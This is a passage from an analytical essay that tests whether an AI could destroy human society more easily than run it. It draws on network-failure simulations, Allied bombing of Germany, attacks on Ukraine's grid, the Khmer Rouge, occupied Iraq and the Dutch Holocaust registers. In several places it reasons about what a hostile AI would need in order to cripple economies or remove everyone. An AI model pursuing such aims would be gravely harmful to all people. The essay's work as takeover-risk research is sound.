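With four links per node, a single network holds together until it has lost 75% of its nodes at random, but a pair of interdependent networks collapses at 39%. The largest cluster of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing, whereas the pair drops abruptly from 31% of its nodes working to almost none. With 2.6 links per node, a random loss of 6% is enough to make the pair collapse.

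Hubs also stop protecting against random loss when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. For a given average number of links per node, networks with bigger hubs have more poorly connected nodes, and Buldyrev and colleagues found that pairs of such networks collapse after fewer random losses.

This simulation gives the strongest support of any to premise 2, that wrecking a society takes far less knowledge than running it, because a random attack requires no knowledge of the network. *Multilayer network science* (2025) reports that physicists have since confirmed the abrupt transition in coupled superconducting systems, but that does not show whether societies behave this way. In the model, a node has exactly one partner, no reserves and no replacement. Any group that loses contact with the largest cluster stops working at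 once, whereas a town that loses its connection to the grid may have generators.

### Making a network work, defending it and repairing it

These simulations measure how much an attacker has to know, but not how much it takes to run the system, because nobody in them has to make the network do anything useful. Judged by the largest cluster alone, building a network would also take hardly any knowledge, since links placed at random among unconnected nodes form a large cluster once the average passes one link per node. But a factory needs particular parts from particular suppliers, and random links won't provide them. For the claim in premise 2 about running a system, we still have to rely on Hayek's examples and on the argument from control theory that meeting changing requirements takes a steady flow of information.

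The nodes in most of these simulations also do nothing to defend themselves. *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (2025) analyses a game in which self-interested agents decide which links to pay for and whether to buy protection. An attacker then infects one node, and the infection spreads through unprotected ones. In large networks, the agents end up almost as well off after the attack as they would have been without an attacker, although nobody plans the defence. However, the game favours the defenders because there is only one attack and they can prepare for it.

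The attack simulations also leave out repair, which can make a large difference. *A look at the way we look at Complex Networks Robustness* (2019) distinguishes robustness, the capacity to resist damage, from resilience, the capacity to recover or adapt. The simulations measure robustness. Hu and colleagues leave recovery out of their benchmark, and stress that a successful attack shows that a network can be broken at a certain cost but doesn't predict what any particular attacker will do. Farr, Harer and Fink found in *Easily repairable networks* (2014) that some networks can withstand any number of attacks in exchange for a modest increase in repair costs.

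Whether parts of a network can substitute for a lost input affects both how much damage an attack does and what the attacker has to know. In *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*, Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose links represent inputs. If every input is necessary, losing one can do a lot of harm. In a collection of 2,030 software packages with 9,496 dependencies, cutting a single dependency left 442 packages without something they required. If nodes can continue with their remaining inputs, the losses are smaller, and different scores best identify the critical links.

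An attacker would therefore have to know where substitutes exist. In simulated networks, Niu and colleagues found 90% of the original sources by tracing about 7% of the final outcomes back to them, but they had to trace about 88% to rank the links reliably by importance. Learning what a system depends on is much easier than learning which dependencies matter most. In an economy, the people who use an input are the most likely to know what could replace it, and even they may not find out until they need a replacement.

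## Wartime campaigns to cripple an economy

In 1899 the banker Ivan Bloch argued that modern war had become impossible. Industrial countries relied on long supply chains and imported food, so Bloch expected a war to cut off their trade, starve their people and destroy their capacity to resist. *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (Harrison, 2020) describes how the belief that economies were this fragile became widespread before 1914 but proved a poor guide to the First World War. German submarines sank many British ships, but British farmers and consumers switched from meat and sugar to bread and potatoes, and the country avoided hunger and kept fighting.

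The Allied bombing of Europe in the Second World War provides a second test of premise 2, that wrecking a society takes far less knowledge than running it. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) contains the strongest historical evidence against that premise. Allied air forces dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs, and the US government set up a large team to find out what the bombing had achieved. Its investigators inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas, tracked down official records and questioned nearly all the surviving leaders.

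### Choosing ball bearings

American air commanders wanted to bomb particular industries in daylight and relied on economists to choose them. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, trace the planners' main framework to Wassily Leontief, who described an economy by the goods each industry takes from the others. In London, the Enemy Objectives Unit, staffed mainly by economists, developed criteria for choosing among industries, according to a former member's account, published by the CIA. The planners looked for parts and materials used in many different weapons. They expected a shortage of one of these to spread from factory to factory until war production collapsed.

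Ball bearings seemed an ideal target. Engines, vehicles and machine tools all contained them, because they let shafts turn with little friction, and plants around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's supply. The Survey later agreed that Germany could not have kept up its war production without enough bearings.

The Americans lost 36 of the 200 bombers that attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943. In September, bearing production there was 35% of its level before the raid. On 14 October, 228 bombers attacked again. The Americans lost 62, and another 138 came back damaged. The air force could not sustain such losses and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

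Yet the Survey found no evidence that the attacks on the bearing industry had "any measurable effect on essential war production". Germany gave one official charge of bearings, with unlimited priority in requisitioning workers and materials. The official's staff spread production over more sites, and engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. Meanwhile, factories drew on large stocks. The bombs had also damaged buildings much more than the machines inside them. By the autumn of 1944, bearing production was back to its old level despite further raids.

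The Allies dropped about 12,000 tons of bombs on ball-bearing plants, half of one per cent of the total, and the four-month pause gave Germany time to rebuild. The small tonnage and the pause help to explain why bearing production recovered, but not why arms production held up while bearings were scarce. German arms production did stop growing between mid-1943 and early 1944, but historians attribute that to raids on the Ruhr, the loss of an aluminium plant and the dispersal of aircraft factories. Harrison also points out that nobody has built a model of the German economy good enough to estimate what it would have produced without a particular raid, so a finding of "no measurable effect" doesn't rule out a small one.

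### Olson's explanation

The economist Mancur Olson explained the failure in 1962. According to Harrison's VoxEU column, Olson thought the planners had wrongly assumed that each product requires fixed amounts of each input. On that assumption, halving the supply of ball bearings would halve the output of tanks. But Germany was using many of its ball bearings where plain bearings would have done. Olson argued that only some uses of any good are essential, and that a country that loses part of its supply can maintain those uses by giving up others.

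Suppose a country makes 1,000 ball bearings a month. It uses 600 of them to build 60 tanks, and the other 400 go into goods such as farm machinery and trams. An attack then destroys half the bearing plants, leaving 500 bearings a month. A planner who assumes that each tank will still need ten bearings and that every user's supply will be halved will expect 30 tanks a month. Even if the government gives every bearing to the tank factories, the planner will expect only 50.

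But the tank designers find that plain bearings will work in four of the ten places. A tank now needs six ball bearings, so 60 tanks a month need 360, which leaves 140 for everyone else. Suppose the redesign takes three months, and until then the tank factories need 600 bearings a month and other users can get by on 100. Demand is then 700 a month, and a stock of 600 covers the monthly shortfall of 200 until the redesign is finished. The country never builds fewer than 60 tanks a month, though it has far fewer bearings for its farms and trams.

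The same example shows that substitution has limits. Once the tanks have been redesigned, their production falls only if the country loses more than 64% of its bearings. If it loses 90%, it can build at most 16 tanks, even if all the remaining bearings go to tanks. Olson stressed that substitution works only if the economy is rich enough to have many less important uses to cut and some of the supply survives.

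To predict that half the bearings would be enough, an attacker would have to know that four places in each tank could do without them. Such knowledge is scattered among many people, as Hayek described, but in the German case prices did little to coordinate it. An official with sweeping powers moved workers and materials, and engineers knew what could replace what. A society can therefore adapt to an attack without a free market, as long as the people who understand its machines are still there.

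Before the Second World War, Britain imported more than three quarters of its wheat, butter, cheese and sugar. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half the rate of the war's first nine months, but calorie consumption per person had hardly changed.

### Who paid for the adaptation

In February 1944 and the weeks that followed, the Allies also hit every known aircraft plant in Germany. The German air force still accepted more new planes in March than in January, and it accepted 39,807 over the whole year, up from 15,596 in 1942. The Survey's director for overall effects wrote much later in Outlook India that the attacks on ball-bearing and aircraft plants were "sadly useless".

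Allied bombing did harm Germany's economy by forcing it to disperse its factories. According to Harrison and Voth, Germany moved 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944, which took more than 70% of its available construction materials. The scattered plants were less efficient and depended more on the railways. German sources estimated that dispersal alone cut potential production of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between the summer of 1943 and early 1944.

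Civilians bore most of the loss, and Harrison and Voth call the civilian economy a shock absorber. British investigators compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had largely escaped, using monthly data from April 1943 to June 1944. Total production in the bombed towns fell 13.7% short of the others, but war production fell only 6% short, and that gap narrowed as German officials got better at making civilian industry absorb the damage.

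Germany could absorb only so much damage. Rations shrank, and in Bavarian towns the annual death rate rose from 122 to 191 per 10,000 in 1944. Harrison argued in 2020 that bombing did little or nothing to break German morale, but Harrison and Voth now cite research that partly contradicts this. In cities that the Allies bombed at least once, the chance that a resistance group would start operating was 7.6% in a month without bombing and 17.6% in a month with it. Fear of unrest made the regime reluctant to ask for further sacrifices, which limited how many more resources it could move from civilian uses to the war.

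### Oil and transport

Two campaigns did much more damage. The first, which began in May 1944, targeted the synthetic oil plants, which turned coal into fuel and made all of Germany's aviation gasoline. By September, monthly production had fallen from 175,000 tons to 5,000. In December the German army launched its Ardennes offensive without enough fuel and counted on capturing Allied stocks. Early in 1945, 1,200 German tanks massed at a bridgehead on the Vistula could not move because they lacked gasoline, and Soviet forces overran them.

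Germany tried everything for its oil industry that had worked for bearings, including appointing an official with overriding priority and assigning as many as 350,000 workers. But the oil plants were too large and complex to break up and scatter. Synthetic oil was already a substitute for the imports Germany expected to lose in a war, so there was little left to replace it.

Even so, the Allies had to bomb Leuna, the largest plant, repeatedly to hold down its output. Several thousand workers had it partly running again about ten days after the first raid, and only two days after a later one. The Survey counted 22 attacks on Leuna and 18,328 tons of bombs, more than the Allies dropped on the ball-bearing industry. The plant averaged 9% of its capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

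The plants also supplied ingredients for explosives and rubber. By the end of 1944, monthly production of synthetic nitrogen had fallen from about 75,000 tons to about 20,000, and munitions makers were mixing rock salt into their explosives to make supplies last.

The second campaign targeted railways and waterways, and the Survey considered it the decisive blow to the German economy. The railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in one week of August 1944, but only 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. Coal could no longer reach the factories and power plants that ran on it, or even some of the locomotives.

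According to Harrison, the British investigators compared 31 railway districts and found that the whole decline in traffic had occurred in the 23 that the Allies had bombed. They also found that arms production fell one or two months after rail traffic did, but this evidence is weaker because it covers only ten months, when everything in Germany was collapsing at once. The two teams also disagreed about oil. The Americans wished the Allies had bombed the oil plants earlier and more often, while the British blamed the final fuel shortage mainly on the railways, which could no longer distribute the remaining fuel.

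Harrison thinks transport was different because substitution depends on it. A factory that loses a supplier can switch to another only if something can carry the goods. Roads took less than 3% of Germany's commercial freight, so they could not replace the railways and canals. Traffic could go around one broken bridge, but not around hundreds of simultaneous breaks. Japan's war economy collapsed in much the same way after American submarines and aircraft cut its shipping routes.

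Harrison corrects Bloch's picture of the economy as a machine that stops when it loses a part. Harrison thinks the economy is more like a network that repairs itself, and that an attacker has to break the connections through which the repairs are made.

### Economic attack and combat

The Allies could not have carried out the transport campaign in 1943, because German fighters would have shot down too many bombers. Long-range American fighters changed this in early 1944 by escorting the bombers and seeking out German fighters. By that spring, although German factories were still making aircraft, the German air force had lost so many planes and experienced pilots that it could no longer resist effectively.

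The economic campaign in turn helped the armies by keeping German fighters away from the Eastern Front. More than half of the 93,000 military aircraft that Germany built after 1941 were fighters, and from 1942 it kept more of them in the west and over Germany than on the Eastern Front. Harrison concludes that economic attack and combat are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. Broadberry and Harrison, introducing a collection of cases since 1688, go further and describe economic warfare as ineffective without fighting or a credible threat of it.

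If these cases are a guide, an AI could not expect to avoid a fight by quietly disabling a few key industries. It would first need enough force to stop people from defending and repairing what it attacked, and Dean Ball doubts whether an AI could get into that position.

### Ukraine's electricity

Like transport, electricity is used by almost everything, and few users can replace it for long. Allied planners left Germany's power system alone, partly because they believed its grid could make up for losses in one area with power from another. The Survey concluded that they were wrong. German officials had known their power supply was precarious and had worried that the Allies would find out. The planners had underestimated how much damage the loss of electricity would do, though they had overestimated the effect of losing bearings.

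Russia has targeted the power system in its war against Ukraine. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that before 2022 Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of generating capacity that could be turned up on demand, and that it lost 19 gigawatts in the first year to occupation, destruction and damage. In a 2024 assessment, the IEA credited repairs, alternative supplies, lower demand and fairly mild weather with getting the country through the first two winters.

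Ukraine lost more than 9 gigawatts of capacity to attacks in the spring of 2024, according to Huxiu's *战火中遭受重创的乌克兰能源设施及其教训* (2026), a Chinese overview of the damage. Yet it had more than 15 gigawatts available before the next winter, which the Ukrainian research group DiXi Group considers enough to have avoided widespread, regular power cuts. If these sources count capacity in the same way, Ukraine had about 10 gigawatts left after the spring attacks and regained about 5 within months. It made more repairs in 2025 and added small generators and batteries.

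The winter of 2025–26 was much harder. Huxiu puts demand in January 2026 at about 18 gigawatts, when only about 11 gigawatts of capacity were running. Aris (2026) reports in *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity* that temperatures inside some Kyiv homes fell to −10°C, and that capacity stood at 12 gigawatts in August 2026, compared with just under 60 before the war. The share lost depends on what one counts.

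Strikes have intensified again as winter approaches. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* that almost 700,000 families had no power in mid-November. Mukhina's *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* (2026) reported that repeat strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish repairing it.

Ukraine has lost about two thirds of its generating capacity, measured against the IEA's pre-war figure. Russia attacked the power supply, which nearly everything depends on, and caused great suffering, but after four years it has not made Ukraine surrender. Repairs, rationing and imported power have kept the country going, though recent reports suggest that repairs may now be falling behind the damage.

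### An attacker with more force and nothing to preserve

These campaigns support two different conclusions about premise 2. To stop a factory, an attacker had to find it and hit it with enough force, but needed little understanding of the economy. Predicting which losses would stop the whole economy was much harder, because that depended on how millions of people would respond. Trained economists with a government's resources got it badly wrong. This seems to me to count heavily against the premise when an attacker has to choose its targets carefully.

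More force makes the choice matter less. Harrison and Voth divide the bombing of Germany's economy into three periods, and measure the losses on an index in which arms production in early 1942 is 100:

| Period | Bombs on economic targets per quarter | Share of these on transport | Arms production lost per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until early 1943 | 7,000 tons | 1,000 tons | none |
| Spring 1943 to summer 1944 | 81,000 tons | 27,000 tons | 16 points |
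| From summer 1944 | 285,000 tons | 113,000 tons | 123 points |

Each ton of bombs did about twice as much damage in the last period as in the middle one. Harrison and Voth offer this as a conjecture, and Germany was also losing on every front by then. But it fits the ball-bearing example, where tank production did not fall until losses passed a threshold. An attacker that could destroy 90% of every important input would not need to know which uses were essential or which inputs could replace others.

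An attacker who did not want to preserve anything would also judge success differently. The Allies wanted to stop Germany from fighting, so German officials frustrated their plan by protecting arms production at the expense of civilians. Shifting the damage from tanks to food and housing would not frustrate an attacker who wanted to harm the whole society. Much of what the Survey counted as successful adaptation would therefore not protect against such an attacker.

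Outside resources also help a country withstand attacks on its economy. Britain had American supplies, Germany drew on occupied Europe, and Ukraine imports electricity from its neighbours. People facing a worldwide attack would have no unaffected country to turn to.

The Allies devoted more than a third of their war production to air forces, and lost about 40,000 aircraft and 160,000 aircrew. An AI would still need comparable means to cripple an economy this way. If it relied on the same power plants and railways as everyone else, it would also have a reason to preserve them.

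Even when Germany's war economy collapsed, most of the people in it survived. The Survey estimated that bombing killed at least 305,000 people, about 0.4% of the population. In 1945, the industrial buildings and equipment in what became West Germany were worth 20% more than in 1936. Allied armies occupied the country before anyone could see whether its economy would have recovered by itself, but most of the people and machines it would have needed were still there.

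## Powers that destroyed an existing order and then tried to govern

The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and the American-led coalition in Iraq each destroyed an existing order within days or weeks, then tried to govern the same country with the same leaders and much the same resources. They allow a closer comparison of the two tasks than the Allied bombing of Germany does, because the air forces were not also trying to run the German economy.

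### The Khmer Rouge

On 17 April 1975, the Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, captured Cambodia's capital, Phnom Penh, after five years of civil war. By that afternoon, soldiers with bullhorns were ordering the city's two million residents into the countryside, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Day One*. The ECCC, the tribunal that later tried the movement's surviving leaders, found that the soldiers expelled the whole population, including hospital patients, often at gunpoint and with almost no warning. Many people died on the march.

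The order to leave applied to everyone, so the soldiers didn't have to know who lived in the city or what they did there. The new rulers got rid of the rest of the urban economy in the same way. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, they shut the banks, abolished the currency and free markets, and confiscated private property.

The speed is a little misleading because the few days cover only the last step. The Khmer Rouge had already emptied towns in territory they captured earlier, and they needed a five-year war to reach Phnom Penh.

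The leaders planned to pay for everything else with rice exports. *Justice and Starvation in Cambodia*, a legal history of the famine that followed, describes their Four-Year Plan of August 1976. The plan set a target of three tons per hectare on average, nearly three times the existing yield and more than Cambodia had ever achieved. It forecast a total crop of 26.66 million tons between 1977 and 1980, and exports of almost 7 million tons worth $1.39 billion. Pol Pot told a party meeting that the production and export figures had been "estimated fairly precisely". According to Chinese trade statistics reprinted in *Kampuchea-China Economic Relations as Indicated by Official Democratic Kampuchea Records* (Heder and Pheana, 2026), Cambodia's exports of all goods to China, its main backer, totaled $34 million in 1977 and 1978.

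In a 1976 speech, Pol Pot called the economic fight "not as difficult as the fight against the American imperialists" because its obstacles were plain: whether there was water, and what kind of fertilizer and seed to use. These are the kind of facts Hayek thought no central planner could hold, since the answers differ from field to field and from month to month. The regime often imposed uniform rules anyway. In many areas it had fields rebuilt as one-hectare squares, and the new embankments often interfered with irrigation channels that already worked.

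The plan also set how much rice each zone had to deliver, based on an expected yield of three tons per hectare, and didn't adjust the amount to the actual harvest. Suppose a district has 1,000 hectares and must deliver a quarter of its expected 3,000 tons, about the share of the forecast crop that the plan set aside for export. If the land yields only one ton per hectare, the district still has to deliver 750 of its 1,000 tons. Its people are left with 250 tons instead of the planned 2,250.

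A local official who admitted the shortfall risked execution as a saboteur, while districts that reported reaching the target could fly a special flag. Officials therefore had strong reasons to overstate their harvests, and the people they governed went hungry because the difference came out of their food.

Honest reports would also have had to pass through each level of the hierarchy to reach the leadership. The ECCC tribunal's guide to its findings describes a strictly vertical system in which instructions went down and reports went up one level at a time. Neighbouring units communicated very little, and only the Standing Committee, the small group at the top, had a broad picture of the country. In Hayek's example of tin, the adjustment to a shortage spreads from one user to the next. The Khmer Rouge had abolished the markets that would have let this happen with rice, and had not replaced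 them with anything that could do the same.

Officially, everyone was entitled to about 0.85 kilograms of rice a day. The centre kept careful track of how much rice it collected from each zone, but had no systematic check on what people ate. The regime was measuring the wrong quantity, and its punishments made even the collection figures unreliable.

Some of the bad news did reach Cambodia's leaders, though, so the famine can't be put down to missing information. Ieng Thirith, the minister for social affairs, toured the northwest in mid-1976 and saw people without homes, ill with diarrhoea and malaria. She concluded that enemy agents had infiltrated the party there, and a purge followed. That December a leader, possibly Pol Pot, told a party meeting that three quarters of the country had failed to provide for its people properly, and blamed this on the party's policy not having reached every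 area. Even if the leaders had known the state of every field, they would still have starved people if they had kept taking the rice. Cambodia is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for premise 1, that no single agent can hold the knowledge needed to run a society.

*Justice and Starvation in Cambodia* puts famine deaths under the Khmer Rouge at 500,000 to 1.5 million. The tribunal estimates that 1.5 to 2 million people, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the population, died under the regime from all causes, including execution.

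Most of the starvation came well after the regime emptied the cities. Hunger and disease spread among the evacuees in 1975, but famine doesn't seem to have been widespread that year, when the regime left most of the small harvest alone and many evacuees had to fend for themselves. Mass starvation began around the end of 1976. By then the regime was collecting its quotas, had banned private gardens and foraging, and was replacing family meals with communal ones. It needed armed militia in the villages to enforce these bans. One survivor remembers local officials searching houses every three days for rice, cooking pots and anything else of use.

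The Vietnamese army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in January 1979. The fighting disrupted planting, and by one estimate that year's rice harvest was a third of what the country needed. Once nobody stopped them, most people found enough to eat by growing other crops, fishing and foraging, so the mass starvation that newspapers around the world had predicted happened only in some areas.

The Khmer Rouge's rule complicates premise 2, that wrecking a society takes far less knowledge than running it. The regime wrecked Cambodia's institutions quickly and with hardly any information. But as long as people were free to use what they knew, they could survive without banks, markets or cities. To keep them from recovering, the regime needed armed men in the villages for years. It wanted people's labour, so it had reason not to use more direct violence on the whole population. An attacker that simply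 wanted everyone dead could have done so.

### Iraq under the Coalition Provisional Authority

The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003, and American troops took the centre of Baghdad on 9 April. The Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation government headed by the American diplomat Paul Bremer, then abolished most of what remained of Saddam Hussein's regime with two short orders. The first, on 16 May, barred senior members of the Baath Party from government jobs. A week later Bremer signed the second, the five-page *Order Number 2 Dissolution of Entities* (2003). It dissolved the army, the air force, the intelligence services, three ministries and many other bodies, including the National Olympic Committee. The defence ministry alone had some 400,000 employees.

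Bremer had set out the reasons in a memo on 19 May, which is unusually good evidence of how much the occupiers had to know. They had no lists of the people who worked for the dissolved bodies and no contact with the officials who had administered them. They could still dismiss everyone with a single sentence, but they needed names to pay severance. Bremer wanted to give most of those dismissed a month's wages to reduce the risk of unrest, terrorism and crime. The payments had to wait while staff began to assemble the names with help from the intelligence agencies.

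The ban on senior party members raised a similar problem, since somebody had to work out who they were. Bremer presumed that every officer with the rank of colonel or above was one unless the officer could show otherwise. This spared the Authority from investigating thousands of officers, but it also meant misjudging some of them.

Bremer also had to decide what to keep. According to the memo, several bodies had undoubtedly been part of Saddam's system in large part, but one of them, the interior ministry, oversaw the police, customs and, "incredibly, the sewer system". Another ran state factories with civilian uses, and a third administered the universities. Bremer spared all three for the time being. If he had abolished everything, he would not have needed to know which ministry looked after the sewers. An AI that wanted to get rid of people but keep the power stations would be in something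 like Bremer's position.

Governing Iraq took much more paperwork than removing its old institutions. By June 2003, the Coalition Provisional Authority had replaced a reconstruction office set up earlier that year (Halchin, 2007, *The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA)*). Eleven weeks after dissolving the old army, Bremer issued *Order Number 22 Creation of a New Iraqi Army* (Coalition Provisional Authority, 2003). When the Authority handed over power on 28 June 2004, its orders had reached *Order Number 100 Transition of Laws, Regulations, Orders, and Directives* (Coalition Provisional Authority, 2004), which set out what would happen to the earlier ones.

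The rebuilding went on long after that. American troops stayed until the end of 2011, and their number peaked at about 170,000 in 2007. The United States provided about $60 billion for reconstruction, including more than $20 billion for the Iraqi army and police. Even so, in June 2014 a much smaller force of Islamic State fighters drove the new army out of Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities.

Lack of knowledge only partly explains why the occupation needed so much money and so many troops. Much of the money and most of the troops went into fighting an insurgency, which some of the dismissed soldiers had joined. In the terms used earlier, that is a need for force. Bremer has also argued that the order changed little, because the army had already gone home during the invasion. If so, the invasion had already mostly destroyed the army, and the order only made it harder to call the soldiers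 back.

People remember both cases because the governing went so badly, so they don't show how often powers that destroy an order go on to govern well. After 1945 the Allies abolished the German army and the Nazi Party, and West Germany had a working state within a few years, run largely by Germans. The Khmer Rouge would probably have governed any country badly. But the difference in information between destroying and governing doesn't depend on their incompetence or Bremer's. A government can dismiss 400,000 people without a staff list, but it needs one to pay them.

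### Selective and indiscriminate destruction

The emptying of Phnom Penh and the dissolution of the Iraqi army needed little information because they were indiscriminate, applying to everyone in the city or the army. Selective destruction, which spares some people, requires the destroyer to tell people apart and find its targets. This may take the same records and clerks that a government uses to collect taxes or pay pensions.

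The Khmer Rouge used both selective and indiscriminate methods. While they were emptying the towns, they also hunted for officials of the defeated government and executed at least 250 of them at Tuol Po Chrey. People could sometimes avoid being singled out by concealing who they were, as many doctors did, but this could not exempt anyone in Phnom Penh from the evacuation.

For everyday purposes the regime used a cruder test. Anyone who had been living in government territory on 17 April was classed as one of the "new people", who received the worst food and work. Many of them were peasants who had fled to the towns to escape the war. Like Bremer's rule about colonels, the test was easier to apply than judging each person's loyalties, but it misclassified many people. A power that doesn't mind such mistakes can choose whom to target with fairly little knowledge.

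In *The Dark Side of Numbers*, Seltzer and Anderson (2001) examine how states have used population data to harm people, and they classify the data by its level of detail. Totals for a country or province are of limited use for planning a raid. Raiders can use counts for a small village or city block to decide where to go. But if the target group lives among other people, they need records of named individuals to know which doors to knock on.

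Governments have often taken special counts of groups they were expelling or controlling. In the 1830s, the US War Department took censuses of the Choctaw, the Creek and the Cherokee in connection with their expulsion from the lands east of the Mississippi. On the San Carlos reservation in Arizona in the 1880s, each man had to wear a brass tag whose number matched his name in a book, and show it on demand. The authorities meant to keep the people at San Carlos alive and under control, which also required records.

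In 1940 about 1.5% of the nine million people in the Netherlands were Jewish. By the entropy formula, someone who knew only that percentage would gain 0.11 bits of information on average from learning whether a particular resident was Jewish. For the whole population this comes to about a million bits, less than a phone uses to store one photograph. An attack on everyone in the country would need none of this information. It was hard to get despite its small size, and the Germans could get it mainly because Dutch officials had spent years building the means to do so.

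### The Dutch population registers

Before the war, the Netherlands set up a register to follow each resident from "cradle to grave", as its director, H. W. Methorst, put it. In 1936 Methorst and J. L. Lentz wrote that the data on a person might one day be so complete that people could speak of a "paper human" (quoted in Young, *Administration II*). Germany invaded in 1940. By early 1941 Lentz, who then headed the registration office, had adapted the system to produce special registers of Jews and Roma.

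*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) describes how the German occupiers registered Jews in the Netherlands. In January 1941 they ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and 160,820 people did, of whom the Nazis classed 140,001 as Jews. Copying the forms onto cards took months, even with 25 extra typists. The German security police didn't want to wait, so they also demanded lists from the municipalities, province by province. Lists of addresses go out of date as people move, and the police demanded new ones in 1942, although mayors already had to report every change.

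The paperwork continued after the deportations. *The administrative concealment of the fate of the persecuted Jews* (2022) points out the paradox that the occupiers had personal data recorded that they later needed destroyed or concealed, to hide what had happened to the people it described.

Only 27% of the Jews in the Netherlands survived the Holocaust, a far lower share than in Belgium or France. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller compare the three countries in *General Introduction Part II*, written for EHRI, a European network of Holocaust archives. The table combines their figures with survival rates from Croes. The last column gives the share of victims who fell into German hands through the regular local police. For France, it also includes deaths in French internment camps.

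| Country | Jewish population | Survived | German police | Share of victims taken by regular local police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 27% | 4,700 | 24% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 60% | 1,800 | 17% |
| France | 320,000 | 75% | 7,400 | at least 61% |

A larger share of Jews died in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France under German occupation. The historian Johan Blom thought the most important reason was the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, above all its nearly complete register and its identity cards, which were hard to forge. Belgium and France had worse registers, and people there were more used to evading their governments. Seltzer and Anderson agree that the Dutch registers and cards "played an important role". They add that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided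 registering.

Croes disputes much of this. He and Peter Tammes matched the municipal lists against a book commemorating the dead and calculated how many Jews survived in each of 306 municipalities. The authorities registered Jews in the same way everywhere, but 52% survived in Enschede and only 12% in Winschoten. Croes concludes that registration alone did not doom people. He also found no sign that, outside Amsterdam, German Jews fared better than Dutch Jews, although Jews of other nationalities did.

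The variation between towns is strong evidence that other things affected survival, but it is weaker evidence against the importance of the registers than Croes suggests. A factor that is the same in every town can't explain why the towns differ, but it can still lower survival in all of them. If, for example, good registers cut survival by a third everywhere, then without them 18% would have survived in Winschoten and 78% in Enschede, and the gap between the towns would be at least as wide. Croes's data also come from the registration lists, so they can't show what happened to people who didn't register, though he believes hardly anyone refused.

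Comparing countries is a better test, and Griffioen and Zeller don't include the registers among their main causes. France had lists too, and in July 1942 French police used names and addresses from their files to arrest almost 13,000 Jews in the Paris region. Griffioen and Zeller put more weight on how freely the German police could act, the French government's choices, and how early people could find organized help with hiding. That help was available about eight months earlier in Belgium than in the Netherlands. Griffioen and Zeller attribute about a third of the gap between the Dutch and Belgian death rates to the Dutch police, whom the Germans had reorganized and put under their command.

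The registers also became less useful once people stopped obeying orders. In both the Netherlands and Belgium, about half of those who received a written order to report for deportation ignored it. At least 28,000 Jews in the Netherlands went into hiding, and no register could show where they were. Croes estimates that the persecutors caught at least 12,000 of them, compared with at most about 8,200 in Belgium, where a similar number hid. He suspects that this hunt, which relied on informers and bounty hunters and which historians had neglected, explains much of the low Dutch survival rate. One group of 54 Dutch Nazis, paid for each person they caught, captured about 8,370 Jews, though it isn't clear how many of these were in hiding.

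On this evidence, the registers probably helped the Germans a good deal in identifying people and calling them up, but much less in finding those who had fled. An AI trying to remove everyone would have no use for the first kind of help, since it would not be sorting people into groups, but it would still have to find those who hid.

### The people who carried out the orders

In the autumn of 1942, thirty German trains were ready to deport Jews from France, but none ran. The French government, facing protests from church leaders and pressure from the United States, had stopped large-scale arrests in early September. The names were on file, but too few people were willing to make the arrests, and the Germans had only 7,400 police for the whole of France, compared with about 100,000 French police.

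Belgian and Dutch cities show the same dependence on a smaller scale. In Antwerp, where the Germans forced the city police to help, 35% of the Jews survived, compared with 63% in Brussels. In Amsterdam the regular police went from house to house making arrests in September 1942, but within weeks they had become so reluctant that the Germans replaced them with units of Dutch Nazis.

The people who obeyed these orders also supplied information that the orders did not contain. The order to empty Phnom Penh took one sentence, but each soldier still had to see which houses were occupied and decide what to do about a locked door or someone who refused to leave. In control theory terms, the soldiers were thousands of small closed-loop controllers, and the leaders could use them just by giving a command. Bremer's five pages likewise had an army to enforce them. An AI that issued such an order would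 need either people who obeyed it or machines that could do what those soldiers did. Either way, the whole operation would need a substantial amount of information, even though the centre might need very little.

None of these powers was trying to get rid of everyone, so they are weak evidence about how hard that would be. The Khmer Rouge needed workers, and at least three quarters of Cambodians survived their rule. The closest case is the persecution of Jews in the Netherlands, where the Germans wanted to kill all of them. The Germans had names, addresses and a police force under their command, in a flat and crowded country with few places to hide. Even so, an estimated 16,100 Jews were still alive in hiding when the occupation ended.

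## Campaigns to eradicate species and diseases

Governments and conservationists have often tried to eradicate animal populations and diseases. These campaigns are the closest studied parallel to removing humanity, because they too succeed only if none of the target population is left. A campaign to control rats, by contrast, can succeed by reducing their number. The Threatened Species Recovery Hub, an Australian research programme, says the aim on Macquarie Island, between New Zealand and Antarctica, was to eradicate every single pest animal, and "any other outcome is failure".

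### Why the last survivors cost most

Suppose an island has 100,000 rabbits, and each time hunters sweep the whole island they find and kill 90% of those still alive. The first sweep kills 90,000 rabbits and the second kills 9,000. If the rabbits don't breed in the meantime, about ten will be left after four sweeps, and the fifth will kill nine of them. Every sweep costs the same, say $900,000, because it covers the same ground. A rabbit therefore costs $10 to kill in the first sweep and $100,000 in the fifth. The hunters then need two more sweeps to reduce the chance that any rabbit is still alive to about 1%.

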